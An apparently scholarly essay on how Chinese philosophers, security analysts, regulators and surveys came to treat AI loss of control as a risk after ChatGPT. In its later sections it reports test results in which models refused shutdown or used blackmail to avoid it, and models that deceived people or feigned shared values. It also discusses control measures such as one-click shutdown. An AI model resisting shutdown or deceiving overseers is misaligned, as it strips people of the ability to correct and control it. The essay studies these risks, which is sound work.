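Several of the limits Xu described in 2023 no longer exist. Chatbots can now search the web for today's news and accept images, and general-purpose models can steer robots. Xu predicted that a system of this type would never grasp how distant sentences in *War and Peace* were related, or list the characters in a novel it hadn't seen, because engineers trained it on short passages. Current models can read a long novel at once and do both. AI systems have also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which is difficult to reconcile with his claims that they were incapable of real innovation and could only repeat received opinion.

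He could fairly point out that engineers now train models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, as well as to predict text. The newer results therefore don't show that he was wrong about the methods of 2023. But people worried about control care about what the systems can do, however they were trained.

None of this affects Xu's claims about selves and bodies. A model that proves a theorem still hasn't tasted anything, and Xu can still deny that it has an authentic self. Some of his practical warnings also still apply. Models still produce flattery and invented facts, and researchers now test for both. The part of his case that bore on takeover was his low opinion of what the systems could do, and that part depended most on the state of the technology.

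### Sun Xiangchen's artificial colleague

One of Xu's colleagues in the same school drew almost the opposite lesson from these advances. In *哲学AI* ("Philosophical AI"), Sun Xiangchen, Jia Zihan and Zhang Qi (2026) criticised philosophers who keep looking for something that people have and AI lacks. A line between humans and animals can last because animals hardly change within a human lifetime, but AI changes every year. People thought intuition was beyond AI until AlphaGo, and artistic creation until the image and music generators. Sun, Jia and Zhang think that philosophers keep moving the line because they want to defend humanity's special position. Xu's test with Brutus is a good example of such a line, though the paper doesn't mention it.

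They tried working with AI instead. Microsoft's AI division in Asia, where Zhang is president and Jia an intern, built one AI agent from Sun's writings and another from those of an unnamed prominent American philosopher of gender. The two agents then debated the family and the individual. In the early rounds they mostly repeated themselves. After several adjustments, Sun's agent used the phrase "a rooted freedom", which it had taken from the internet. Sun had never used the phrase but thought it fitted his theory. He couldn't always tell whether a new point followed from his work or was invented, but he thought an invention could still be useful if it was logically coherent.

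He concluded that the agent was more like a friend than a tool, but the experiment doesn't show this. Sun decided which versions were good and could ignore all of them, which is how people use tools. Two of the three authors also worked for the company whose product they were describing.

Sun and his co-authors, unlike Xu, discuss loss of control, but only briefly and near the end. They warn that people may gradually lose both their understanding of AI and their control over it, because nobody can fully explain its decisions, and that it might come to develop without human help. AGI could overturn the foundations of civilisation within decades, they write, and alignment is far from enough to restrain it. They propose "symbiosis", which they think may be the only way out. People once accepted that they shared the world with higher powers, and the ancient Chinese and Greeks consulted oracles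 before important decisions. But human priests interpreted the oracles, and human rulers decided whether to obey them. A superintelligence might not leave people that choice. The remedy is much weaker than the diagnosis, because they give no reason why a superintelligence would agree to live with people on terms that suit both sides.

With no known text by Sun on the subject from before ChatGPT, his warning counts as a first statement.

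### Yang Qingfeng's case against the tool view

Yang, who thinks that superintelligence would be a new agent and not a better instrument, made the most systematic attack on the tool view in his 2025 essay on the continuity thesis. Yang distinguishes four versions of it:

1. AI is a tool without intelligence, like a hammer. It can't take any initiative towards its user.
2. AI is an auxiliary tool. It helps people make decisions and carry out tasks, but has little effect on the people themselves.
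3. AI is an enhancing tool that strengthens human memory, reasoning and other abilities, as language models help people to search and translate.
4. AI is a tool that affects civilisation. People can't realistically give it up, and their leaders need an ethics for dealing with it.

Each version allows AI more influence than the one before. Xu's papers don't fit neatly into any of them. He describes ChatGPT as something like an auxiliary tool for experts, but he also thinks it weakens rather than enhances its users' judgement, which would affect civilisation on a large enough scale.

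Yang's main objection is that the tool view confuses what people ought to do with what AI is. He argues that the sentence "AI is an auxiliary tool", which he attributes to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others, looks like a description but really means that people should stay in charge and not depend on AI too much. That norm may be good advice, but it doesn't describe the machine. For example, an office might require staff to check every letter an AI drafts. An inspector who read only that rule would think people were in charge, even if the staff had stopped reading the letters months ago.

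Yang also objects that the tool view puts human beings at the centre, and so rules out in advance that AI could be anything in its own right. On that view, he adds, all progress is just the same instrument getting better. He cites a scale from Google DeepMind on which AI is a tool only at the lowest level and later becomes a consultant, a collaborator and an expert. This is weak evidence, because the levels are named after the jobs people give an AI, and a company can hire an expert and still decide what the expert works on.

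The charge of confusing "is" with "ought" fairly applies to the end of Xu's paper on imagination, where he asks why people shouldn't always define AI as a tool. Defining AI as a tool wouldn't bring it under control. But Xu first argues that AI isn't alive, lacks full imagination and can only assist people. Those are claims about what AI is, and Yang would have to answer them separately.

A defender of the tool view could also make it a description by defining a tool as anything whose purposes come from someone else. A guided missile changes its own course but is still a weapon, because people chose the target. By this definition, the robot with the improvised hammer is also a tool. The definition is reasonable, but it makes the tool view much less comforting. Yang's own fear is of a superintelligence that ends civilisation by pursuing a human goal too far, and such a machine would still be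 a tool by this definition.

Or the defender could accept that the tool view is a norm and call that its strength. The scientist Zhou Zhihua took roughly this position in 2018, when he argued that researchers should build obedient tools because strong AI might not obey. Yang can't refute this by arguing that AI might become an agent, since that possibility is the reason for the rule. But a rule protects people only if developers follow it. In 2022 Xu trusted that no organisation would want a weapon it couldn't control. Companies now sell agents that work for hours without supervision, and customers buy them for that independence.

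## Why did others see a problem of governance, security or ideology?

Liang Zheng also thought of AI as a tool, but he expected that regulators would have to work to keep it one. He is vice dean of the Tsinghua institute for AI governance that Xue Lan directs. In May 2023 *Wenhui Bao* quoted him at length in an article on AI risk, which it printed beside its interview with Zeng Yi about the pause letter.

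Liang described the difficulty as a case of the Collingridge dilemma. Before a technology exists, regulators can't foresee its effects, so they don't know what to regulate. By the time the effects are visible, it is often too late or too expensive to act.

He was fairly optimistic because he thought people had escaped this dilemma many times by adjusting their rules as a technology developed. His example was the car. Manufacturers fitted brakes before selling cars in large numbers, inspections and certificates followed, and by his account people were still adding safety features such as the airbag more than a century after the car's invention.

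The airbag is an odd example for an argument that institutions adapt in time, since many people died in crashes before it was introduced. Societies could learn from crashes because each one killed only a few people, and others could then improve the design. They could learn the same way from chatbots that invent sources or leak data, but not from what Stix and colleagues call strict loss of control, which is permanent, so nobody could use the lessons.

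Liang conceded that AI seemed different this time because it was moving "too fast", and his argument depends on rules changing about as quickly as the technology. But he considered the regulatory response timely so far. Chinese regulators had published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT's release. He said the draft restricted the technology in three ways: developers must use reliable data, providers must tell people when AI has generated something, and those responsible must answer for any harm. He also wanted rules graded by risk, with strict limits in sensitive fields and little more than a labelling requirement for office work and entertainment.

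A company could obey all of this and still build a system that nobody could switch off. Liang probably saw no need for a rule against this in 2023. He compared intelligence to a sphere. AlphaGo was a pinpoint on it, and large language models covered only the surface and were still far from the core. So his calm came partly from a low opinion of the models, which Xu Yingjin shared, and partly from confidence in institutions.

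Liang ended by saying that people would look back on this period and see clearly that AI is a tool, but that to guarantee it always remains one, they must follow its development closely and govern it quickly. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because if AI were a tool by nature, it would need no guarantee. He may have meant that AI is a tool for as long as people keep it under control. That view is more sensible but less comforting, because it gives him a reason to worry if regulators fall behind. Without an earlier text by Liang for comparison, the article can't show whether his view had changed.

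### The danger of coming second

Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong had a much higher opinion of ChatGPT than Xu or Liang did. They wrote that it let people see the dawn of AGI, and they expected AGI to drive human progress. But they were worried because an American company had reached this point first.

Huang is a professor of journalism and communication at the Central University for Nationalities, and Yao was a master's student in international relations at Huaqiao University. Their article for a Chinese journal of international security mentions events of May 2023. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington translated it into English as *A Reshaped World?*

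Huang and Yao argue that a lead in AI tends to grow. A country that makes a breakthrough in algorithms or computing power can use it to speed up its other technologies. Latecomers then follow the leader's line of research, which lets the leader set the rules, and the winner eventually takes nearly everything. They call this a "Matthew effect", after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. Poorer countries would suffer most, since their main advantage is cheap labour, and AI makes labour less valuable. A country that can't freely import chips would also find it hard to catch up. It would have to either depend on the leaders for technology or take over the industries they no longer want.

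They also expect weaker countries to become transparent to stronger ones. An official who wants useful advice from ChatGPT has to give it documents, and nobody outside OpenAI can be sure where those documents go. A strong country could also use AI to piece together a weaker one's port shipments and movements of key resources to learn early that it was preparing for war, while the weaker country couldn't do the same.

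Huang and Yao believe that the United States has always tied its leadership in AI to preserving its hegemony. In *Chinese Assessments of AI*, Arcesati comments on their article and notes that this pessimistic view became more common in China after Washington began to restrict exports of advanced chips.

Huang and Yao sort the effects of ChatGPT on national security under six headings, which cover public opinion, data and ideology, the balance of power, warfare, law and crime, and unemployment. None of them is about an AI system escaping human control. Their closest concern is that technology companies will "hijack" the power of the state, but that would still leave people in control. Their article shows that a scholar could be very impressed by ChatGPT, and alarmed by it, without becoming more afraid of superintelligence.

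If the main danger is falling behind, the obvious remedy is to build faster. Arcesati reports that Huang and Yao want China to set up regional organisations that share training data and technology, as a counterweight to an American-led alliance. A country that builds faster has less time to test its systems, which worsens the danger that worried Zeng Yi and Zheng Nanning.

The two fears don't always lead to opposite policies. In March 2023 Chinese companies were still trying to match ChatGPT, so a verified halt to training beyond GPT-4 would have given them time to catch up with OpenAI. Someone who cared only about the balance of power had a decent reason to support the pause letter, if he trusted the Americans to stop. Huang and Yao expected competition to become more zero-sum, which would make such trust difficult.

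Other security scholars did consider loss of control a risk. Li Yan directs an institute for technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank. In an interview covered by Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* in autumn 2025, she accused the United States of waging a "tech war" and of using ideologically tinted models for cognitive warfare. She also named two dangers to the whole world: that people would lose control of advanced, self-learning AI, and that great powers would misjudge each other.

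Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, connected these two dangers in an essay for the centre's collection *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026) ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"). Xiao argued that as AI becomes more autonomous and harder to understand, governments will have more trouble telling a malfunction from an attack. To take an invented example, a Chinese network-defence system might malfunction and shut down an American port, and the US government would have to decide within hours whether China had done it deliberately. Xiao therefore wanted the two countries to treat AI safety as a shared problem, even while they compete.

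In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University used *shikong* largely for crises and arms races that get out of hand. He feared that AI would speed up a battle until commanders could no longer follow it. Fast machines and frightened people could cause this kind of loss of control without superintelligence.

### Whose values does a chatbot carry?

Two claims connect AI with ideology. One is that generative AI spreads political content and values that threaten a country. The other is that talk of superintelligence is itself an ideology that serves Western countries or technology companies. A person can accept either claim without accepting the other.

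Huang and Yao argue the first claim in detail. They say that whoever decides what a model learns and which answers it tends to give holds "discursive power", the power to shape how people talk and think. Users reveal their interests, way of speaking and perhaps identity when they chat with ChatGPT. With enough conversations, a state could profile a whole group and tailor propaganda to it, whereas older propaganda gave everyone the same message. A state with enough influence over the world's online data could also plant material there to give models trained on it a political slant.

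They also worry about domestic authority. Once anyone can make a convincing video, the government and established media lose much of their power to settle what is true, and people may dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Creemers points out that the Chinese leadership has worried about public opinion since at least 1989, so the concern about ChatGPT extends an older one.

Xu had also complained that OpenAI's political values shaped its chatbot's answers, but he was mainly concerned about users who stop thinking for themselves. Huang and Yao see the state as the potential victim. They show how such propaganda could work, but they don't measure how many people it persuades.

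Dong Ting, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, put forward a milder version in 2026. Dong expects future influence campaigns to target machines more than people. In a few years, an AI assistant answering a question about Taiwan or trade might present a false article posted today as authoritative background. Models produce such material too fast to delete, so Dong wants countries to publish their own records in machine-readable form. Dong also thinks either country could be the victim, while Huang and Yao present the United States and its allies as the main culprits.

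Concern about content affects what Chinese researchers test. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has observed that foreign tests tend to look for malicious intentions and dangers from the most advanced models, while Chinese tests focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a test in which CAICT and the technology company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes out before it answers. Six per cent of these passages touched on sensitive categories, which the testers called a new type of content security risk.

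Researchers also read a model's reasoning to look for signs that it plans to deceive people, so work on censorship could produce tools that help with loss of control. But a model can be perfectly obedient about politics and still resist being switched off, so passing the usual Chinese tests is weak evidence that it would accept shutdown.

The second claim is much harder to find, and searches turned up no Chinese article from 2023 to 2026 that presents fear of superintelligence as a Western ideology. Liu Yongmou came closest to the corporate version of this claim in 2025, when he called AGI a marketing ploy. Lu Chuanying, a professor of politics and international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai, wrote in the Tsinghua collection that two "narratives" dominate discussion of AGI. One comes from researchers, who ask what intelligence is and how to build it, and the other from companies,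 which promise to reach AGI with bigger models, more data and more computing power. Lu objected that both groups give the state too small a role.

Lu added that China's strategy documents don't explicitly mention AGI. In his view, China treats general AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy, while the United States bets on a breakthrough by a few large companies. He considered both approaches rational and thought it very uncertain whether AGI would ever arrive. His argument was about who sets the terms of the debate, and he never called the idea of AGI an illusion.

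Even if companies promote superintelligence for profit, it could still be possible and dangerous. A company that exaggerates its product's power in order to attract investors may eventually build something that powerful.

### Serious, but not soon

On 24 November 2025 CAICT released its *AI Safety/Security Research Report* (ChinAI's translation of the title), which Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* summarised in its next issue. The report acknowledged that AGI might become self-aware and that people might lose control of it, and gave these risks a "medium-low" priority.

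The researchers ranked risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they are, and how mature the technology is. Grave dangers that are likely and present in existing systems come first. Leaks from customer-service chatbots get medium priority because they are less harmful, but common, and the technology is in wide use. Loss of control over AGI would do enormous harm, but the researchers thought it was unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. They still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

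The ranking has two weaknesses. If "maturity" refers to the AI itself, the researchers may be counting one fact twice, because the main reason to think AGI won't escape control soon is that nobody has built it yet. They also seem to leave out how long it takes to prepare. A town that expects a great flood in fifteen years and needs fourteen years to build a sea wall has to start work next year, even though the flood is unlikely in the near term. Regulators who wait until loss of control looks likely face Liang's dilemma, since they will be acting at the point where he said action is often too late or too expensive. Monitoring helps only if the warning comes early enough, and nobody knows how many years it would take to make a superintelligence controllable.

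The academy's next report made the low ranking harder to defend. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance"), published in January 2026, discussed self-aware AI only in a closing passage about the distant future, when its researchers expected AI to become more than a tool. But among the industry's present challenges, it listed an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests. It also cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid shutdown in 84 per cent of runs.

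These situations were artificial, and people could still turn the models off. But the models showed, on a small scale, behaviour that would matter in a superintelligence, and under the academy's criteria that behaviour can't count as unlikely because it has already happened. The ranking might need to list "loss of control" twice, once for resistance that testers can already observe and once for a superintelligence that escapes permanently.

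Scholars can rank a danger low and still take it seriously, since a catastrophe can be both terrible and improbable this decade. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which came out the same month as the ranking, refers to risks to human survival, according to *AI Safety in China*. The academy's Guo Sumin and Hu Naying contributed to it, and Zeng Yi was one of the project's two leaders.

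Some legal scholars would prepare for an AI catastrophe even if its probability were low. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, proposed in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance") that designers imagine an AI "Chernobyl accident" and work backwards from it. They would set safety thresholds, examine the worst case and build in backup safeguards, much as nuclear engineers do.

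Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wanted to use the law to prepare for AI's risks. He led the drafting of one of two model AI laws by Chinese scholars. In an essay from late 2025, he cited scientists' warnings that superintelligence might threaten human survival, and argued that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have the power to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk systems. He wanted strict conditions on this power to prevent abuse. He also rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later, so he had much less faith than Liang in regulation that follows the technology.

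Zhou's conditions would be difficult to write. If the government has to prove a system is dangerous before acting, it may act too late, but if suspicion is enough, officials could use the power against any company they dislike.

### Loss of control in the official framework

Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, released the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* on 15 September 2025, a year after the first version. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped write it. The framework isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect it to influence technical standards and perhaps later regulations.

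The drafters put loss of control at the top of a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. They want a system of human control at critical stages, and they want people to make the final decision. For "extreme situations" they suggest circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let an operator stop a system immediately.

One-click control resembles Zhao Tingyang's Gödel bomb, except that a person has to press the button. The operator can use judgement, so ordinary learning won't set it off by mistake, but he has to notice the danger in time.

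Sheehan and Singer cite a Chinese-language explainer of the new version by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology. Hong considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the new version's most important changes, because it brought existential risks into policy. Among these he included weapons of mass destruction, which is a risk of misuse, as well as AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour.

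The longer and more prominent discussion of catastrophic risks could mean that the drafters now think loss of control more likely. It could also mean that they consulted more experts, read more foreign reports or had another year to write. Sheehan and Singer describe the discussion as deeper than in the first version, so the subject wasn't entirely new. They count nearly thirty risks in the document and see no sign that loss of control will displace political content as the regulators' main concern.

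*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes the new version as a move from a static list of risks to managing AI throughout its life. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, notes that the new version keeps the overall structure of the first and adds finer categories and a system of grades. The grades depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and on what scale. In principle, regulators could therefore apply stricter rules as models become more capable, without having to predict when superintelligence will come.

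The item's meaning is also unsettled. Chinese writing has no established definition of "loss of control" for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from CISS, the Tsinghua centre where Xiao works, so officials could agree to prevent it while thinking of quite different events.

CAICT's ranking is closer to an estimate than anything Sheehan and Singer report from the framework, because its researchers said that loss of control was unlikely soon. But no earlier ranking is known, so it can't show whether they had become more or less worried. They had considered the subject by April 2024, when the academy's first safety benchmark included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

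For now, officials seem to have made loss of control a higher priority without deciding that it is close. On 22 September 2025, one week after the framework appeared, the same standards committee issued guidelines for AI emergencies. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, but don't mention loss of control. Their examples of the most serious level include large-scale misinformation that threatens national security. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in a speech quoted by MIRI. He also called for early warning and emergency response systems. To cover loss of control, these will need procedures for a machine that won't stop.

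## How widespread was the change, and did ChatGPT cause it?

A few dozen scholars, many of them famous, are known to have written or signed something about superintelligence after ChatGPT. Their colleagues may have changed their views too, or may have paid no attention. Several groups have tried to gather opinions more broadly, but none asked the same people twice, let alone before and after November 2022.

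Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by experts and officials in both countries. For China, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find more search terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials and senior academics who advise them. They looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or security threats, and said they weren't trying to describe the debate about how likely such risks are. Their collection therefore can't show how many Chinese experts are worried. They call the scholars who fear existential risk an "influential minority".

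The dates of the statements are more useful. The Chinese part has twelve quotations, seven from two official documents and five from scientists. At least two of the scientists' quotations, and probably three, are older than ChatGPT. Fang Binxing, who directs a network security laboratory at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might come to defend their "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves, which would be a disaster for humanity. If ChatGPT had created this worry in China, a collection from 2024 should contain very few such statements from before ChatGPT's release.

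### Two surveys about a pause

Zeng Yi, who signed the pause letter, also surveyed other people in China about it. The Center for Long-term AI, which he runs, and his research centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences put an anonymous questionnaire online within days of the letter's launch. By 4 April 2023, 566 people had answered, according to *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"*.

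Of these, 27.39 per cent supported a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Another 5.65 per cent wanted to pause research on all large models, 30.57 per cent opposed a pause, and 29.51 per cent thought it wouldn't work. The last group is hard to interpret, because someone can be very worried about AI and still expect laboratories to ignore a pause. Zeng's position didn't get especially strong support, which makes it less likely that he and his colleagues steered the result.

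They also asked whether an ethics, safety and governance framework should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, and 90.81 per cent said yes, as did 82.66 per cent of those who opposed the pause. These answers show strong support for regulation but give little evidence of respondents' views on superintelligence, because someone who worried only about hospitals leaking patients' records would also have said yes.

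Superintelligence comes up only in the reasons people gave for supporting or opposing the pause. Some supporters feared that large models might become conscious, enslave humanity or destroy the world. Some opponents thought the models were overrated and would never have abilities beyond human imagination. Zeng and his colleagues don't say how many people gave each reason, which is what would matter most for measuring a change of view.

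The sample was not limited to scholars. The acknowledgements mention academics, people in industry and members of the public, and the survey groups answers by field, not by occupation, with philosophers counted under the humanities and social sciences. The same centre's survey on strong AI came closer to a sample of scholars, because it questioned students and scholars in AI-related fields. It found that 76 per cent of them thought strong AI was achievable, but it was also carried out only once.

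A year later, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students, about half at Tsinghua and half at Peking University. They recruited them on 18–20 April 2024 through online platforms that only current students can use, and paid each of them between 3 and 20 yuan. The students were less worried than the scientists who teach at their universities and sign international warnings:

| Question | Agreed | Disagreed |
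|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months? | 35.16% | 43.29% |
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% | 7.49% |
| Should the Chinese government regulate AI? | 85.3% | 6.03% |
| Will AI one day be more intelligent than humans? | 50% | 32.59% |
| Could AI eventually threaten the human race? | 17.32% | 63.71% |

The last two rows imply that nearly a third of the students, at minimum, expected AI to become smarter than people without agreeing that it could threaten humanity. These students would take an impressive new model as evidence of what AI can do, but not of whether it is dangerous. When Corvino and Li asked for the most likely causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when students ranked their concerns about AI itself, existential risk received the second-most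 first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy. So a fair number of students took the possibility of an AI disaster seriously, even though most didn't expect one.

The figure of 17 per cent is less certain because Corvino and Li asked students how worried they were about an eventual threat, but reported the answers as agreement or disagreement that the threat could be extinction-level. A student might think the danger is possible and still not worry about it.

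Self-censorship is a smaller problem than one might expect. Students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, which could have made them cautious, especially on questions about government regulation. But someone who helped run *Survey* wrote on the forum LessWrong that the students they met were relaxed about taking part and mostly found it amusing. Most of the questions were also not obviously political.

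Support for a pause was 33 per cent in the 2023 survey and 35 per cent in the 2024 survey, but these figures aren't comparable. The populations differ, the second question covered all large-scale systems, and only the first survey let people answer that a pause would be ineffective. A slightly better comparison is with an Ipsos poll that Corvino and Li cite from January 2022, before ChatGPT, in which 78 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, almost the same as the students' 80 per cent. Ipsos didn't poll elite students, so this can't rule out a change, but the comparison provides no evidence that ChatGPT made educated young people in China more pessimistic.

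### More papers, and a small community

Concordia AI released the 2026 edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China* on 14 July, according to its *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives figures for research output. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 main research groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write roughly one paper in ten.

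These numbers measure what scholars do, not their opinions. Writing a paper takes more effort than signing a letter, but a researcher can study how to make models refuse dangerous requests without believing that superintelligence is possible. Two single months are also weak evidence of a trend, particularly as Chinese researchers may have published more about AI of every kind. Both months came long after ChatGPT's release, so the increase can't show what effect the release had.

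Other observers describe the worried scholars as a minority. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, writes that China has a community concerned with the most advanced AI, but that it seems to have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. She thinks the main Chinese debate is about how quickly the country can adopt AI without weakening the Party's control over information and social order, while Americans debate how to balance speed with safety. As evidence, she cites a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which lists six kinds of AI risk, starting with hostile forces using fake videos and automated accounts to divide society.

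The general public's views may be even further from the signatories'. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a report by the journalist Lily Kuo, describes warnings of AI doomsday as remote and distinctly Western for many people in China. Kuo suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. People who trust the state to do this have a reason to stay calm about more capable models, whatever they think of ChatGPT. Their confidence would be misplaced if the AI had already copied itself abroad.

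jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, although their leaders now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If that impression is right, the people building these systems have accepted only the first half of the argument that alarmed Zheng Nanning.

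### From a few scientists to a national network

According to Singer and colleagues, some Chinese technical experts had been concerned about catastrophic AI risk since at least the late 2010s. The concern reached policy in September 2021, when a science ministry advisory committee chaired by Xue Lan published norms calling for AI to always remain under human control. At the time, China still had hardly anything that could be called an AI safety institution.

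The number of meetings and research projects then grew quickly. Sheehan reports that in June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence devoted a full day of its conference to the safety of advanced AI, with leading Chinese and Western scientists. Chinese researchers surveyed alignment methods and built tests such as SALAD-Bench, which checks whether a language model would help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or psychological manipulation. Universities did most of this work, and the leading Chinese companies published little.

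In November 2023 China attended the British government's summit on advanced AI at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety. The announcements made some well-connected Chinese experts want one for China. When the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject at the Beijing academy's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. Zeng announced a Chinese AI Safety Network that same month. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing to become the national institute. Websites appeared that claimed to represent such an institute.

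The winner was a coalition called the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted in Paris in February 2025. Tsinghua University is at its centre, and its members include the Beijing academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association's website was only in English. In its Chinese name, the order of "safety" and "development" is reversed.

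The association is therefore poor evidence of belief in these risks. Singer and colleagues think that some of its leading experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government backed it mainly to have a place in international discussions. A government that didn't believe in the risks could set up the same body for that reason.

The association has at least given concerned scholars a place to speak. According to Concordia AI, it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. At the same conference, Chinese companies renewed voluntary safety commitments under the association's name. DeepSeek had signed the first round but was missing from the second, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that none of the Chinese companies that had signed separate international commitments had fulfilled them. Zhipu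 had signed those at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later.

### What each cause would predict

If ChatGPT caused the change, warnings should have begun soon after its release, and they should mostly be about what it showed, that a machine could talk fluently about almost anything. Other causes would have led to warnings at different times or about different things.

| Possible cause | Date | Expected trace | What happened |
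|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Nov 2022 | Early warnings about machines and language | Two Fudan philosophers wrote about this in May 2023 |
| GPT-4 and the pause letter | March 2023 | Fear of training still larger models | Zeng and others signed the letter |
| Geoffrey Hinton's warnings | From May 2023 | Warnings that start after he spoke and cite him | Some people signed before he spoke; Wang Xingfu cited him in 2025 |
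| Bletchley summit | Nov 2023 | New institutions more than new fears | Calls for a Chinese safety institute from mid-2024 |
| Reasoning models | From Sept 2024 | Concern about planning and unpredictable behaviour | Yang Qingfeng cited a warning about this in April 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | Concern about Chinese models, or enthusiasm that crowds it out | Some of each |
| Evidence of deceptive models | Mostly from late 2024 | Claims that existing systems already resist control | The Shanghai statement of July 2025 |

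The statements of 2023 are the best evidence that ChatGPT caused the change. Between late March and the end of October that year, Zeng, Ya-Qin Zhang, Andrew Yao and the two Fudan philosophers all issued public warnings, and most of them have no known earlier writing on the subject. This timing would be an odd coincidence if ChatGPT's release had made no difference, and Sheehan credits ChatGPT with bringing AI safety to wide attention.

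But the cluster came a little late for ChatGPT alone to explain it. Scholars had three and a half months to react to ChatGPT before GPT-4 came out in mid-March 2023, yet the earliest known warnings about loss of control come from the end of March, after both GPT-4 and the pause letter. Xu Yingjin was already testing ChatGPT in February, and he concluded that it was an overrated tool. Three and a half months is a short time in academic publishing, though, and the philosophers' articles of May 2023 must have been under way before they appeared. Still, the letter may have mattered as much as ChatGPT, because it gave scientists a text to sign and journalists a reason to ask them about it.

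Hinton's influence is also hard to separate from the other possible causes. He left Google in May 2023 and began warning that AI might take over, shortly before the extinction statement appeared with his signature. A Chinese scientist who signed it could have been responding to Hinton's reputation, to ChatGPT or to the example of the other signatories, and the signature alone doesn't show which. That October, Yao and Xue Lan wrote a paper on extreme risks with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, so by then Hinton was also their colleague.

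Yang Qingfeng's April 2025 report is evidence against a simple explanation based on ChatGPT. He dated the growing attention to superintelligence from late 2024 and did not include ChatGPT in his explanation. His account deserves weight because he took part in the change he was describing. But he was explaining interest in superintelligence specifically, while many of the 2023 warnings were about AI risk in general. An author who wants readers to care about a problem also has a reason to cite recent news. Yang's explanation and the one based on ChatGPT could both be right if there were two waves. The first, in 2023, would have involved mainly scientists and been about whether AI could be catastrophic. In the second, from late 2024, more philosophers would have asked what a superintelligence would be. Wang Xingfu and Wang Jinlin don't fit this pattern neatly, since they were already asking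 what a superintelligence would be by May 2023.

Reasoning models are a plausible cause of the second wave. Sceptics had been reassured by the belief that ChatGPT merely repeated what people say, and a model that works through a problem in steps would give them reason to reconsider. Ilya Sutskever's warning, which Yang cited, was about such models.

DeepSeek can't have caused the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its R1 model came out only weeks before the launch in Paris, and Zeng had already shown a slide at the United Nations in September 2024 that gave the network almost the same name. DeepSeek could have raised or lowered concern about AI's dangers. Singer and colleagues describe a surge of enthusiasm for AI as a source of economic growth, but they also point out that dangers could now arise first in a Chinese laboratory, making them harder for China's leaders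 to dismiss as an American problem.

Evidence of deceptive models explains a change in the content of the warnings better than it explains who gave them. By mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had reported models that deceived people to reach a goal or pretended to share human values, so the Shanghai signatories could write about existing systems. But most of the senior Chinese scientists among them had already signed the Beijing red line on deception in March 2024, before most of this evidence appeared.

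Another explanation is that concern was already growing from about 2020, and some of the growth after 2022 would have happened without any particular event. Measuring how much would require counting statements by year, including the years before ChatGPT, and comparing them with all Chinese writing on AI. Nobody is known to have done this. The rise in early 2023 looks too steep for the earlier trend to explain, but that judgement is based on well-known cases, which are the easiest to find.

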